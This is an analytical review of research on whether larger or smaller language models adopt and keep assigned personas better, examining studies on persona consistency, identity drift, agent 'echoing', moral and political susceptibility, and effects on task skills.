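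Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, looked at consistency across different kinds of task. Five models took on personas defined by mood, occupation, personality or political stance. They then answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and chatted. Another model, GPT-4o, labelled each piece of open writing, for example as happy or sad. The measure of consistency is normalised entropy:

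$$H = -\frac{\sum_{x \in X} P(x)\log P(x)}{\log |X|}$$

Here $X$ is the set of possible labels and $P(x)$ is the share of responses with label $x$. Entropy is 0 when every response has the same label and 1 when the labels are evenly spread. If nine responses out of ten are happy and one is sad, entropy is 0.47, so a few stray answers raise the score a lot.

The three Llama models allow a rough comparison by size, although they come from different releases. When the persona specified only a political stance, the entropy of the mood labels fell from 0.64 at 3 billion parameters to 0.39 at 8 billion and 0.15 at 70 billion. It also fell with size when the persona specified only an occupation (0.30, 0.21 and 0.05) or a personality (0.54, 0.43 and 0.30).

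None of these personas specified a mood, so this result isn't good evidence that larger models are more consistent in character. The larger models were settling more firmly on a mood that nobody had assigned. Reusens and colleagues attribute such effects to stereotypes about the role and to the model's defaults. When the persona did specify a mood, the larger models were no more consistent, with entropy of 0.00 in the smallest model and 0.07 in both of the others.

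Entropy is also limited because, as Reusens and colleagues point out, it measures whether the labels agree with each other but not whether they match the persona. A model that was told to be sad but answered cheerfully every time would get a perfect score of 0.

Model family mattered at least as much as size. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B have about the same number of parameters, but their entropies with an assigned mood were 0.07 and 0.26. That gap is larger than any between the three Llama models on the same measure. Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B differed by no more than 0.02 on assigned occupations, personalities and political stances, though the Llama model is more than twice the size. Scores varied a lot from task to task (the standard deviation for Ministral's 0.26 was 0.25), so none of these gaps is precise.

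### Acting improves more steadily than knowledge

The CharacterEval results in *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation* also include a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, which falls between the two already compared in size. The separate scores show what kind of role-play improves as models grow. The benchmark uses 77 characters from Chinese novels and scripts, and a scoring model trained for the purpose rates the replies. "Persona behaviour" covers the actions, expressions and tones that the model writes for the character, usually in brackets. "Knowledge exposure" is how much of the character's knowledge appears in the replies.

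| Method | Persona behaviour: 3B | 7B | 14B | Knowledge exposure: 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adjective in the prompt | 2.96 | 3.09 | 3.60 | 1.89 | 2.07 | 1.41 |
| Full character profile in the prompt | 2.77 | 3.03 | 3.33 | 1.26 | 2.25 | 1.39 |
| Example replies in the prompt | 2.52 | 2.72 | 3.01 | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.46 |
| Steering towards one preference (OPAD) | 2.94 | 3.06 | 3.10 | 2.08 | 2.26 | 2.82 |
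| Steering towards the most relevant traits (PDD) | 3.02 | 3.08 | 3.63 | 1.98 | 2.25 | 2.59 |

Persona behaviour rises with every step in model size under all the methods. Knowledge exposure rises at every step only with the last two methods, which adjust the probability of each word as the model writes. With the three kinds of ordinary prompt, it peaks at 7 billion parameters, and with the one-adjective prompt it is lower in the largest model than in the smallest. The 14-billion-parameter model can evidently put more of the character's knowledge into its replies, since adjusting the word probabilities brings out knowledge that ordinary prompts mostly don't.

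The steady gain in persona behaviour doesn't carry over to other families. With a full profile in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 2.83, barely above the smallest Qwen. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 1.93, well below both. A model that writes few stage directions will score badly on this measure even if it grasps the character well. The number it writes probably depends more on its post-training than on its size.

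### How far opposite personas pull apart

A role can also have little effect from the start. In *Persona Lenses*, Shin (2026) tested this with vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Each model received a screenshot of a web page and a one-sentence description of a person, then listed the parts of the page that this person would look at and for how long.

Each description had two versions that differed in a single interest, with one person passionate about sports and the other averse to them. The persona's effect is the share of viewing time the first person gives to the sports section minus the share the second person gives to it. Subtracting cancels out whatever the model would predict for any reader.

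In Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters, results for the two versions of the description differed by 7.6 percentage points on sports, 3.9 on fashion and 1.9 on finance. With 32 billion parameters, the differences were 29.6, 19.6 and 30.8 points, or about four, five and sixteen times as large. The small change to the description affected the smaller model much less, which is the opposite of what we would expect if small models adopted roles more readily.

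But much of the large model's advantage came from matching words. When Shin removed the topic names from copies of the pages, about 70% of the model's persona effect disappeared. A model that matches the word "sports" in a description to a heading containing it is following the persona fairly superficially.

The small 4-billion-parameter model did far better when Shin had it write a short note about what the person would look at before predicting the viewing times. This brought it close to the large model with the ordinary prompt. The small model could therefore work out what the persona implied, but it didn't apply this unless the prompt made working it out a separate step. However, the note also made the models respond to details that should have been irrelevant, such as whether the person enjoyed knitting.

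Shin also measured how strongly the models' later layers drew on the relevant part of the image. If the larger model had taken on its persona more deeply, we might expect this measure to differ more between personas in that model. The difference was larger in the large model on fashion (0.026 versus 0.010) but smaller on travel (0.009 versus 0.055), though most of the travel figures come from a single page. The large model's predictions differed several times more between personas on both topics, so a stronger effect on the output doesn't imply a stronger effect inside the model.

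### When a role asks for what the model would do anyway

A model assigned the role of a patient, considerate nurse will probably score well for staying in character, but it would have been patient and considerate without the role. Adherence scores usually count in-character behavior as success whether or not the role caused it, so they are a poor guide to how much a role changes what the model does.

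*ANIMASK* measures the difference. Six recent models each played the casts of 40 stories, paused partway through. Whenever a character made a choice with consequences, a judge model used the character's description to rate how forcefully someone like that would act, on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose, and cross a line by means such as force, theft or deception. The researchers then replayed the same moment without the persona, keeping only the character's name, location and factual memories.

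The characters' actions fitted their personas at 80 to 86% of decision points, depending on the model. But at about three-quarters of decision points, the action the model chose without the persona also fitted that persona. The action both fitted the persona and differed from the model's choice without it at only 7 to 18% of decision points. These figures may understate what the personas changed, because the scale has only five steps and different actions can land on the same step.

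Two models can have the same adherence score even when the persona affects one's choices more than the other's. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both fitted the persona 83% of the time, but the persona demonstrably changed Claude's choice in 16% of cases and Gemini's in 7%. When the model's default fell outside what the persona allowed, the persona decided the action 59% of the time for Claude and 36% for Gemini.

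Across 546 pairings of character and model, how well a character described its own traits had almost no relation to how often its persona changed a decision. For example, one character, Isolde Varne, places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. The model playing her affirmed this in every interview during the story and got full marks for it. But when the plot called for force, she backed off, and the model made the same choice without her persona.

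*ANIMASK* gives a reason to distrust some comparisons of models by size, though it makes none itself. If a larger model's default behavior happens to suit more characters, its adherence will be higher even if it is no better at staying in a role. This is less of a concern for the results from long dialogues, because models without a persona got poor fidelity ratings throughout, so a high rating had to come from the role. It is even less of a concern for Shin's results, which compare two opposite personas. It is a greater concern for the CharacterEval scores, which have no control without a persona, and for entropy, which can't distinguish a steady role from a steady default.

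### Which kinds of decay shrink with size

In long dialogues, larger models decline less in style, personality and answers about the character, but size doesn't eliminate any of these declines. The largest models of every family and Gemini still had significant losses, and even these models lost the character faster when the user gave them tasks.

One of the starkest lapses in character in *Persistent Personas?* came from the larger Gemma. When asked what kind of drug crack is after 102 rounds of interview as Lestat, it replied, "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant", though its prompt forbade it to say it was an AI. After an equally long task conversation, it explained what the drug was.

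Refusals of harmful requests are harder to interpret. Models refused fewer of them in character than as themselves, and refused more as the dialogue went on and the character faded. This increase was smaller in larger models, with a coefficient of −8.75. That does not establish that larger models kept the role for longer, because their refusal rate in character was already closer to their default and had less far to rise.

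The same caution applies to the characters in *ANIMASK*, whose interview scores typically didn't decline over a median of 18 rounds. Every scene in a story concerns the characters, as does every question in an interview, so an unrelated request, such as one for a recipe, would have been a harder test. Users in these experiments also didn't try to break the role. The results therefore show how brittle a character is over time and when the task changes, but not whether size helps a model stay in role when a user challenges it directly.

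Within those limits, the claim that small models lose a character sooner is right, but the explanation for it is less convincing. If small models took on a role deeply and then dropped it, the role should have had a strong effect at the start. In Shin's experiment, the role had a weaker effect on the small model from the first answer, before it could have faded over a conversation.

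## Why do some studies find larger models holding a role less well?

The best-known result against larger models comes from *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which compared nine models by having them talk in pairs and concluded that larger ones drift more than smaller ones. The study assigned no character when it compared sizes. It measured how much a model's description of itself changed over a conversation, and a model can keep that description steady without ever taking on a character. The result is therefore compatible with *Persistent Personas?*, where larger models lost less of an assigned character over long dialogues.

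### Thirty-six personal questions

In a study by Choi and colleagues, two agents running on the same model took turns answering 36 questions, and each could see everything said so far. The questions come from a 1997 psychology experiment by Arthur Aron and colleagues, who designed them to create closeness between people. Topics include a perfect day, one's worst memory and one's relationship with one's mother. Each model had 20 such conversations.

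After the 12th, 24th and 36th questions, the researchers gave the model 14 psychological questionnaires, with the conversation so far in the prompt. The questionnaires measured 40 traits, such as extraversion, optimism, empathy and interest in artistic work. A trait counted as stable if statistical tests found no significant change between the three points.

Choi and colleagues report the number of stable traits in four groups. The middle column below shows the totals across these groups. The last column leaves out six scales about the partner.

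| Model | Stable traits, out of 40 | Stable traits without the friendship scales, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27 | 21 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 | 15 |
| Qwen2 72B | 16 | 16 |

The remaining two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, had 7 and 5 stable traits, but OpenAI hasn't published their sizes.

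In the middle column, the smallest model of every family is the most stable, but the effect of size is very uneven. Llama has 17 fewer stable traits at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, then one more at 405 billion, while Qwen2 has only four fewer after a tenfold increase in size. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B are almost the same size but differ by ten traits, more than the two sizes of either Mixtral or Qwen2 do. Choi and colleagues conclude that size matters more than model family, but their totals support that for Llama at most.

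The friendship scales don't belong naturally in a measure of identity, because they measure the agent's opinion of its partner, such as whether the partner offers help, loyalty or emotional security. We should expect that opinion to change after two dozen questions written to bring people closer, and the change doesn't mean that the agent's identity has changed. Without these scales, the trend disappears in Qwen2 and shrinks to two traits in Mixtral. Only the Llama result still looks like a substantial effect of size.

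### Stable because nothing was being played

The system prompt in the size comparison told each agent only that it was sharing its thoughts with a partner and should reply briefly. It didn't assign a character such as Lestat or Darwin, so any character that stayed stable or drifted was one the model had supplied itself.

For small models, that character was often the default assistant. Choi and colleagues grouped the replies by topic, and two of the ten most common topics among small models were about being an AI. In one typical reply, the model said it was a digital being without personal experiences. Neither medium-sized models nor Llama 405B, the only model in the "large" group, had such a topic in their top ten. Llama 405B described a childhood holiday at the beach and trying out for a school play. One small model also described rehearsing phone calls before a job interview, but larger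 models told stories about themselves more freely.

An agent that keeps explaining that it is an AI has little reason to change its questionnaire answers between the 12th question and the 36th. If it instead describes a bereavement, a lifelong regret and an embarrassing moment at school, it has a lot of new material that could change them. Choi and colleagues offer much the same explanation, that the larger models treat the details they invent as facts about themselves and change their answers accordingly.

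The questionnaire prompt instructs the model to answer in light of the conversation, so a model that follows the conversation closely will tend to revise its answers as the conversation gets longer. A model that ignores most of it will look steadier. Some of the measured "identity drift" could therefore be the result of better reading comprehension.

The researchers also missed what may be the biggest change, from default assistant to a person with a childhood, because they took no measurement before the conversation. The 11th question asks each agent to tell its life story, so a model inclined to invent a human past had already done so by the first questionnaire. This change is the one most relevant to how readily models adopt a character, and the replies suggest that larger models made it more readily, which is the opposite of what the original claim predicts.

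### What a significance test counts as stable

A trait can count as stable even if it changes in every conversation. Suppose an agent's extraversion score rises from 2 to 4 in ten conversations and falls from 4 to 2 in ten others. Its self-description changes considerably each time, but in no consistent direction. The Friedman test, which Choi and colleagues used for nearly all the scores, compares the order of the three measurements to detect a consistent shift. It would detect none here, so the trait would count as stable.

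The opposite error is possible too, because a very small shift becomes significant if there are enough measurements. The appendix gives a figure for each trait that Choi and colleagues label as the test's Q statistic. Its range and its cut-offs for significance match a related quantity, Kendall's W:

$$W = \frac{\chi^2}{n(k-1)}$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the Friedman test statistic, $n$ is the number of sets of answers and $k = 3$ is the number of measurements in each set. W is 0 when the answers show no common shift and 1 when every set changes in the same order. With three measurements, $\chi^2$ must exceed 5.99 to be significant at the 5% level, so W must exceed $5.99/(2n)$.

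Twenty conversations with two agents, each answering every questionnaire ten times, give 400 sets of answers. With that many, a shift as small as about 0.0075 counts, which is a tiny fraction of the possible range. The ten repeats aren't really independent, because they come from the same agent after the same conversation. Treating them as independent makes small shifts look more certain than they are.

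A count of stable traits gives large and small shifts equal weight. Llama 405B's interest in artistic work counted as one changed trait, with a W of 0.013. Each of its opinions of its partner also counted as one, though these changed far more consistently, with W values of 0.21 to 0.30.

The sizes of the shifts confirm that both larger Llama models changed more than the smallest one, but the change did not increase steadily with size. On three "dark" traits, such as narcissism and a willingness to manipulate others, W was no more than 0.012 in the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.38 to 0.43 at 70 billion parameters, and 0.05 to 0.12 at 405 billion. The values at 70 billion are much too large to be explained by a generous threshold. On a questionnaire about temperament, the largest model shifted most, with values of 0.08 to 0.13 against at most 0.03 in the other two.

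### Giving the largest Llama a persona

Choi and colleagues did assign personas in a second experiment, but only to GPT-4o and Llama 405B, the models they considered to have drifted most. They wrote 20 "low-influence" personas, described as outgoing and goal-oriented, and 20 "high-influence" ones, described as empathetic and emotionally sensitive. They expected a partner to sway the sensitive characters more easily.

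In the results table, Llama 405B had 7 stable traits without a persona, 16 with a low-influence persona and 10 with a high-influence one. One passage of the text swaps the last two figures, but this is probably a mistake, because a later passage and the detailed statistics in the appendix agree with the table.

GPT-4o barely changed, going from 5 stable traits to 2 with low-influence personas and 6 with high-influence ones. The count of 6 is doubtful, because the appendix shows no significant change on any of the six friendship scales for GPT-4o with high-influence personas, yet the results table doesn't mark them as stable. Including them would double the count to 12.

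The increase in Llama partly reflects a smaller sample. The researchers ran only ten conversations for each type of persona, half as many as before, so a shift had to be about twice as large to count as a change. Six of the 16 traits that Llama kept with low-influence personas shifted by 0.008 to 0.014, which would have passed the first test for a change in the original experiment. Even if all six had counted as changes, ten stable traits would have remained, so the sample probably explains only part of the increase.

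With empathetic personas, Llama 405B kept all six of its emotion scores steady, compared with two when it had no persona. With outgoing, goal-oriented personas, it kept all six of its vocational interest scores steady, compared with one when it had no persona. A persona may steady the traits it describes most closely. If so, much of the original drift came from having no role description to follow. That would also fit the results from long dialogues with users, where the models did have one.

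We can't tell from this experiment whether size helps or hurts, because no small model received a persona. The researchers also didn't compare the scores with the persona descriptions, so a stable trait may not match the role, just as low entropy may not in the study by Reusens and colleagues.

### Customers who start talking like the hotel

Giving two agents conflicting roles is a better test of whether models keep a role when talking to another model. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) did this with customers and sellers in hotel booking, car sales and supply-chain purchasing. Each agent had private instructions, its own tools and a score to maximise. The researchers looked for "echoing", in which an agent abandons its role and talks as if it had its partner's role.

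In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was acting as a customer booking a hotel room. After the hotel's agent confirmed the reservation, Gemini confirmed it too and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" In another, OpenAI's o3 was acting as a customer who was supposed to buy battery cells, but it wrote a formal offer to sell 100,000 of them.

Across more than 2,500 conversations, echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the setting. On average, echoing began between the seventh and eighth turns. Most deals still went through, so a developer who checked only whether the agents completed the task would have missed the echoing.

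The only models here that belong to the same family and have published sizes are Llama 3.1 8B, which echoed in 11.5% of conversations, and Llama 3.1 70B, which echoed in 9.1%. The larger model did better, but the difference is too small to mean much because the rate depends so heavily on the judge. When Shekkizhar and colleagues had several models judge the same sample of conversations, GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0% of them and GPT-4.1 in 46.2%. The main results use GPT-4o as the judge, which was stricter than GPT-4.1 about what counts as echoing and agreed with human reviewers 91.1% of the time.

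The gap was much wider in an additional setting, a medical consultation. The 8-billion-parameter Llama echoed in 30% of these conversations, the highest rate of any model, while the researchers observed no echoing in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. This is the strongest evidence about size in the study, and it goes against the idea that larger models hold a role less well. But it comes from one pair of models in one setting, where it can be hard to distinguish a patient who discusses test results sensibly from one who has taken on the doctor's role.

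The scores also leave out conversations that the agents didn't complete, about 7% of the total. If a small model often lost track of the conversation before reaching a deal, its echoing rate would leave out its worst conversations.

Comparisons across model families are weak evidence of inverse scaling here, because the companies don't publish the sizes of the commercial models. Both Llamas echoed far less than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did so in 64 to 73% of conversations, and less than GPT-4o, which reached 58% in car sales. But GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10%. GPT-4o's rate fell to 17% in supply-chain purchasing, so size can't be the only factor. Shekkizhar and colleagues reasonably point to training data and post-training as important influences.

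Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did only a little better than other models, echoing 32.8% of the time on average compared with 37.7%. More reasoning didn't help, since the average was 32.7% at low effort and 32.9% at high effort. Reasoning isn't the same as size, but the result gives some reason to doubt that more capable models keep track of the part they are playing. In their written reasoning, the models rarely checked whether a reply suited the role.

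Requiring each agent to fill in a short description of its role with every message worked better, and echoing in the GPT and Claude Sonnet models fell to about 9%. Like Shin's small vision model, these models evidently had the information about their role but applied it more reliably when they had to write it down.

### Mirroring the partner or returning to the assistant?

Customers echoed more often than sellers in all three commercial settings. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that this is because models learn in training to serve people and almost never to be served. A hotel agent's role is close to that of the default character, while a hotel guest's is close to the opposite.

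A model playing the customer that asks the hotel, "Is there anything else I can assist you with today?" might be copying the hotel's agent or falling back on the default assistant. The two look the same in a sales conversation. If many of these failures are returns to the default, echoing is largely the same kind of drift that appears in long dialogues with users and doesn't need a separate explanation involving the partner.

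The failures favour this explanation because they affected customers more than sellers, whereas pure imitation should affect both about equally often. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the researchers tested 22 configurations of the customer and only three of the seller. Pairing two agents whose roles both differ from the assistant's, such as rival bidders at an auction, would distinguish the two explanations. An agent that mirrored its partner would start arguing for the other bidder, while one that returned to its default would start offering to help.

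### Simulated users

Newer comparisons come from software that tests products on simulated customers. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gave personas to Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, then had them fill in surveys, talk to chatbots, browse websites and operate apps. Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models and Opus its line of larger ones, so the two Claude models can be roughly ranked by size.

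One result shows no sign of a reversal. In a task involving OpenBB, an investment research tool, the personas differed in how trusting they were, and all three models, including the smaller and larger Claude models, put the four trust groups in the same order. The association between trust and the outcome was moderate at best, ranging from 0.228 to 0.363 on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means a perfect match.

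The setting affects how well agents appear to follow a persona. In a separate test of ten behavioural traits, Li and colleagues gave half the agents one version of a trait and half the opposite. Agents behaved as assigned in 366 of 400 trials, or 91.5%. In surveys, chats and websites, agents showed nine of the ten traits in at least four of five trials for each version. In apps, they did so for only six. There were only ten trials per trait in each setting, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about attributing a model's failure in a single task to its size.

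When an agent gets a simple fact about its persona wrong, such as its age, the model may have dropped the role or read the question as addressed to the AI, or the software may have failed to pass on that part of the description. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by running the same model with different wording and different software.

### Which reversals hold up

The drift in Llama is a real reversal. Over a conversation, the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models changed their descriptions of themselves more than the 8-billion-parameter model did, and on several traits they changed too much for quirks of the tests to explain. However, nobody had assigned these models a character. The result shows that a large model left to invent its own character will keep revising it, but it isn't evidence about whether the model would drop a role it had been given.

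The reversal in Qwen2 is an artefact of counting an agent's opinions about its partner as part of its identity. Mixtral's reversal is mostly the same artefact, and the two traits that remain are too few to interpret. It would be a similar mistake to treat larger differences between personas on a moral questionnaire as a failure to hold a role, since a model that plays each persona well should answer differently as each one.

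Experiments in which agents with assigned roles talk to each other don't yet settle whether larger models hold a role less well. In the one usable pair of models in *Echoing*, the larger model held its role better, clearly in the medical setting and barely in the commercial ones. So far, none of these experiments has shown a larger model losing an assigned role sooner than a smaller one from its own family. To settle the question, researchers would need to test more sizes from one family with the same conversation partner.

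## Does a role change small models' judgements and skills more?

A role can change a model's judgements and skills as well as how it talks. A model playing a football fan may rate loyalty more highly than it usually would, and one playing an anatomist may answer more anatomy questions correctly, or fewer. If small models take on roles more deeply than large ones, a role should change their judgements and skills more.

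On moral and political questionnaires, roles seem to change larger models' answers at least as much as smaller models' answers, and on the political test, larger models' answers shift more reliably in the direction the role calls for. The results for skills are mixed. In one model family, an expert role changed the smaller models' scores on individual subjects more, but the losses roughly cancelled the gains, which looks more like disruption than a deeply held role.

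### Two measures of moral change

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* uses 100 one-line characters from a public collection of synthetic personas, such as a hardcore supporter of the Turkish football club Galatasaray, a traditionalist who thinks Christmas should be celebrated only in December, and a critic who dislikes an author's plot twists. Each model answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard instrument in moral psychology, as every character. The questionnaire has 30 questions about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each rated from 0 to 5. The researchers asked each question separately, ten times per character, and collected 30,000 answers per model.

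Two quantities summarise the answers. Moral robustness measures how steadily a model answers when it plays the same character again. For character $p$ and question $q$, let $u_{pq}$ be the standard deviation of the repeated ratings. Robustness is the inverse of its average over all characters $P$ and questions $Q$:

$$R = \frac{1}{\bar{u}}, \qquad \bar{u} = \frac{1}{|P||Q|}\sum_{p \in P}\sum_{q \in Q} u_{pq}$$

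Moral susceptibility measures how much the answers differ from one character to another. Let $\bar{y}_{pq}$ be the mean rating that character $p$ gives to question $q$, and $\bar{y}_q$ the mean of those ratings across characters. Susceptibility is the standard deviation across characters, averaged over the questions:

$$S = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} s_q, \qquad s_q = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|-1}\sum_{p \in P}\left(\bar{y}_{pq}-\bar{y}_q\right)^2}$$

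(The researchers compute $S$ within several groups of characters and average the results, which lets them estimate its error.)

Suppose two models each answer one question about loyalty four times as the football fan and four times as the critic. The first model gives 5, 5, 5, 4 as the fan and 1, 1, 1, 2 as the critic. The second gives 3, 3, 3, 4 as the fan and 3, 3, 3, 2 as the critic. Every set of four has a standard deviation of 0.5, so both models have a robustness of 1/0.5 = 2. But the first model's means are 4.75 and 1.25, which gives a susceptibility of 2.47, while the second model's means are 3.25 and 2.75, which gives 0.35. The two models are equally consistent within each role, but changing the role shifts the first model's answers seven times as much.

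If small models took on roles deeply but held them loosely, they should have high susceptibility and low robustness.

### What happens to moral answers as models grow

In the study's data, model family accounts for most of the variance in robustness, and size has no systematic effect. This provides no evidence that small models are generally more erratic when playing a character than large ones from the same series.

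Robustness is the inverse of $\bar{u}$, which makes differences between models look larger than they are. Most models gave nearly the same rating every time, so $\bar{u}$ is small. Halving it from 0.04 to 0.02 doubles robustness from 25 to 50, but a reader would not notice the difference in the answers.

The researchers report "a clear within-family size effect, with larger variants being more susceptible". Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most susceptible model and GPT-5 Nano the least. They seem to have judged the trend from a chart, since they give no statistical test of it, and most of the families contain only two or three models. The result is weak evidence that larger models are more susceptible, and it doesn't support the idea that smaller ones are.

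The ranking by size is also rough, since for most of these models it rests on labels such as "nano" and "mini".

Low susceptibility in the smallest models may also come from using a narrow part of the rating scale. When the researchers tested the models without any character, GPT-4.1's average ratings for the five moral foundations ran from 0.98 for purity to 4.55 for fairness, while GPT-4.1 Nano's all lay between 3.13 and 3.95. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano show a similar contrast. A model that rates every kind of moral question almost the same is unlikely to draw fine distinctions between a pastor and a disc jockey. This can't be the full explanation, because the smaller of the two Gemini models used more of the scale than the larger one did.

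The choice of characters probably lowers susceptibility for every model. The researchers dropped nine characters because at least one model never gave a usable rating for some question. One was the Galatasaray supporter, who had the highest average loyalty score of all 100 characters (4.72 out of 5).

### Good acting or weak resistance?

Even a well-established size effect on susceptibility would be hard to interpret. A large shift may just be good acting, since a devout believer ought to rate purity higher than a sceptical statistician. It can also be a sign that the model has no firm judgements of its own and follows whatever the prompt suggests. The researchers define susceptibility only as sensitivity to a change of persona, so a high score could mean either.

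Models with higher robustness tended to have higher susceptibility too, with a correlation of 0.27, or 0.41 without the Grok models. A model without firm judgements should instead give inconsistent answers when repeating a character, as well as when changing character. Random variation can't have produced the positive correlation, because unsteady answers leave noise in each character's mean, which raises susceptibility when robustness is low. On the whole, then, the models whose characters differed most were playing each one consistently.

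The Grok models were the exception. They combined low robustness with high susceptibility, the profile expected of small models under the original claim, even though one of them was Grok 4, xAI's flagship at the time.

The direction of a shift is a better clue than its size. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave the Political Compass Test to seven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The test uses 62 statements to place a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Every model took it as each of 200,000 personas from the same collection as the football fan and the critic.

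These descriptions mostly concern jobs and interests, and the researchers at first added nothing political to them. The personas still spread the answers of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models over 14 to 35% of the political map. The answers of models with 70 billion parameters or more covered up to 49%. This agrees with the result for moral susceptibility, but 49% is the highest figure for the large models, and some of them may overlap with the small ones.

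Bernardelle and colleagues then added explicit political labels to the same personas. A right-wing authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction. A left-wing libertarian label moved all the largest models as intended, but it made the economic answers of three of the four smallest models more right-wing. Earlier studies have found that language models tend to lean left and libertarian by default. This leaves them less room to move further that way, which could explain a small shift but not a shift to the right.

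A score such as susceptibility counts a shift in the wrong direction the same as a correct one. A small model can therefore misunderstand a role, change its answers, and still be scored as responsive. To tell the difference, we would have to know how each character should answer, and for most of these characters nobody does. It is unclear, for example, what a retired financial professional or a Latvian-language enthusiast would think about purity.

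These results come from a forced-choice test with English prompts. Seven models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of their other differences, and Bernardelle and colleagues claim only that the pattern is associated with scale among the models they tested. The larger models' wider range might reflect a better grasp of the characters or better knowledge of stereotypes about them, but it doesn't show that the models internalized the characters' politics.

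### When a role costs a model points

A lost point on a test is as ambiguous as a shift in moral judgement. If a model gets an algebra problem wrong after a user tells it that it has only a primary-school education, it may have answered as such a person would, or the extra sentence may have distracted it. *Principled Personas* helps to separate these explanations by comparing persona details that should affect performance with details that shouldn't. The researchers tested a small, a medium and a large model from each of the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks, with 21,575 questions in total. The nine models ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters.

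They used three measures. Expertise advantage is the model's accuracy as a relevant expert minus its accuracy with no persona, so it should never be negative. Robustness here has nothing to do with steadiness over repeated answers. It is the worst result among a set of irrelevant personas $I$, compared with the result for no persona:

$$\text{Robustness} = \min_{p \in I}\left[\text{Acc}(p) - \text{Acc}(\text{no persona})\right]$$

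One set of irrelevant personas gives the model one of twelve names, such as "Your name is Fatima", and another gives it one of six favourite colours. If a model solves 80% of a task with no persona and between 76% and 81% with the names, its robustness is −4 points, which is its lowest score with a name minus its score with no persona. The ideal robustness is 0.

Fidelity measures whether the details of a persona that should affect performance do so in the expected order. An expert in the task's own field should outperform an expert in a related field, who should outperform an expert in an unrelated one. Fidelity is calculated as Kendall's τ, the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If the related expert does best, followed by the expert in the task's field and then the unrelated expert, two of the three pairs are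 right and one is wrong, so τ is 1/3. The researchers applied the same measure to levels of education and degrees of specialisation.

Irrelevant persona details affected performance at every model size, with drops of almost 30 points in the worst cases. Having a favourite colour significantly affected Qwen2.5 3B in 14% of tasks, the lowest rate of any model. It affected Llama 3.1 70B in 59% of tasks, which tied for the highest rate with Llama 3.1 8B when given names. Picking the worst of six or twelve personas will produce some bad results by chance, but that should happen with large models as well as small ones. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that small models are more easily disturbed.

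The researchers sorted the models into four size classes and estimated the effect of size with a regression that allowed for differences between model families and tasks. Size had no significant effect on robustness, on fidelity to education or specialisation, or on the advantage from a fixed expert persona such as "an expert in biology".

There were two exceptions, both favouring larger models. Their performance more consistently reflected how closely an expert's field matched the task. They also gained more from expert personas that another model had tailored to each question, such as "an expert in Minoan civilization" for a question about ancient Crete. A tailored persona is partly a hint about which knowledge the question requires, and larger models have more knowledge to draw on. That could explain the extra gain even if larger and smaller models take on roles in the same way.

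The education personas are the closest test of whether a role changes a model's skills. The largest Llama and Gemma models often did worse when their persona had less schooling, with the expected order in 51 to 88% of tasks. The smaller Llama and Gemma models, and Qwen models of every size, mostly showed no significant relationship between the persona's schooling and performance. So in Llama and Gemma, the larger models' performance matched the role more faithfully. The trend with size isn't significant in a regression that also includes Qwen.

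We can't tell from this whether the large Llama couldn't do the algebra while in the role or was withholding the right answer because the character wouldn't know it, since accuracy would be the same either way. Asking the model to drop the role and solve the problem again would help distinguish the two, but the study didn't include that test.

The researchers tested three prompts meant to stop irrelevant persona details from interfering. The first stated that attributes unrelated to the task should not influence reasoning. The second had the model answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character, and the third combined the two. In Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, these prompts improved robustness, bringing it closer to zero, and preserved the advantage of expert personas. Across all nine models taken together, they did not improve robustness and weakened the expert advantage.

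This is some evidence that large models can keep a role from affecting their work when asked, as the performance part of the claim predicts. But better instruction-following would produce the same result. The revised answers also became less faithful to details that should matter, even in the largest models, probably because the first answer anchored the second.

### Changing personality from the inside

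Prompts make it hard to compare models of different sizes because a larger model may simply interpret them better. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* avoids this problem by giving models a personality without describing it in a prompt. The researchers looked for individual neurons that are active more often in text showing a high level of a trait, such as extraversion, than in text showing a low level. While the model answered test questions, they boosted the neurons for one end of the trait and suppressed those for the other. They did this for high and low levels of each "Big Five" personality trait and compared the ten resulting conditions with the unaltered model.

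The model receives no description of a character, so the experiment tests whether changing its personality also changes its skills, not how well it can play a role. The experiment covers five sizes of Qwen2.5, so differences between developers don't affect the comparison.

The effect on instruction-following stayed substantial from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The effect on two reasoning benchmarks, BBH and the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, was largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion.

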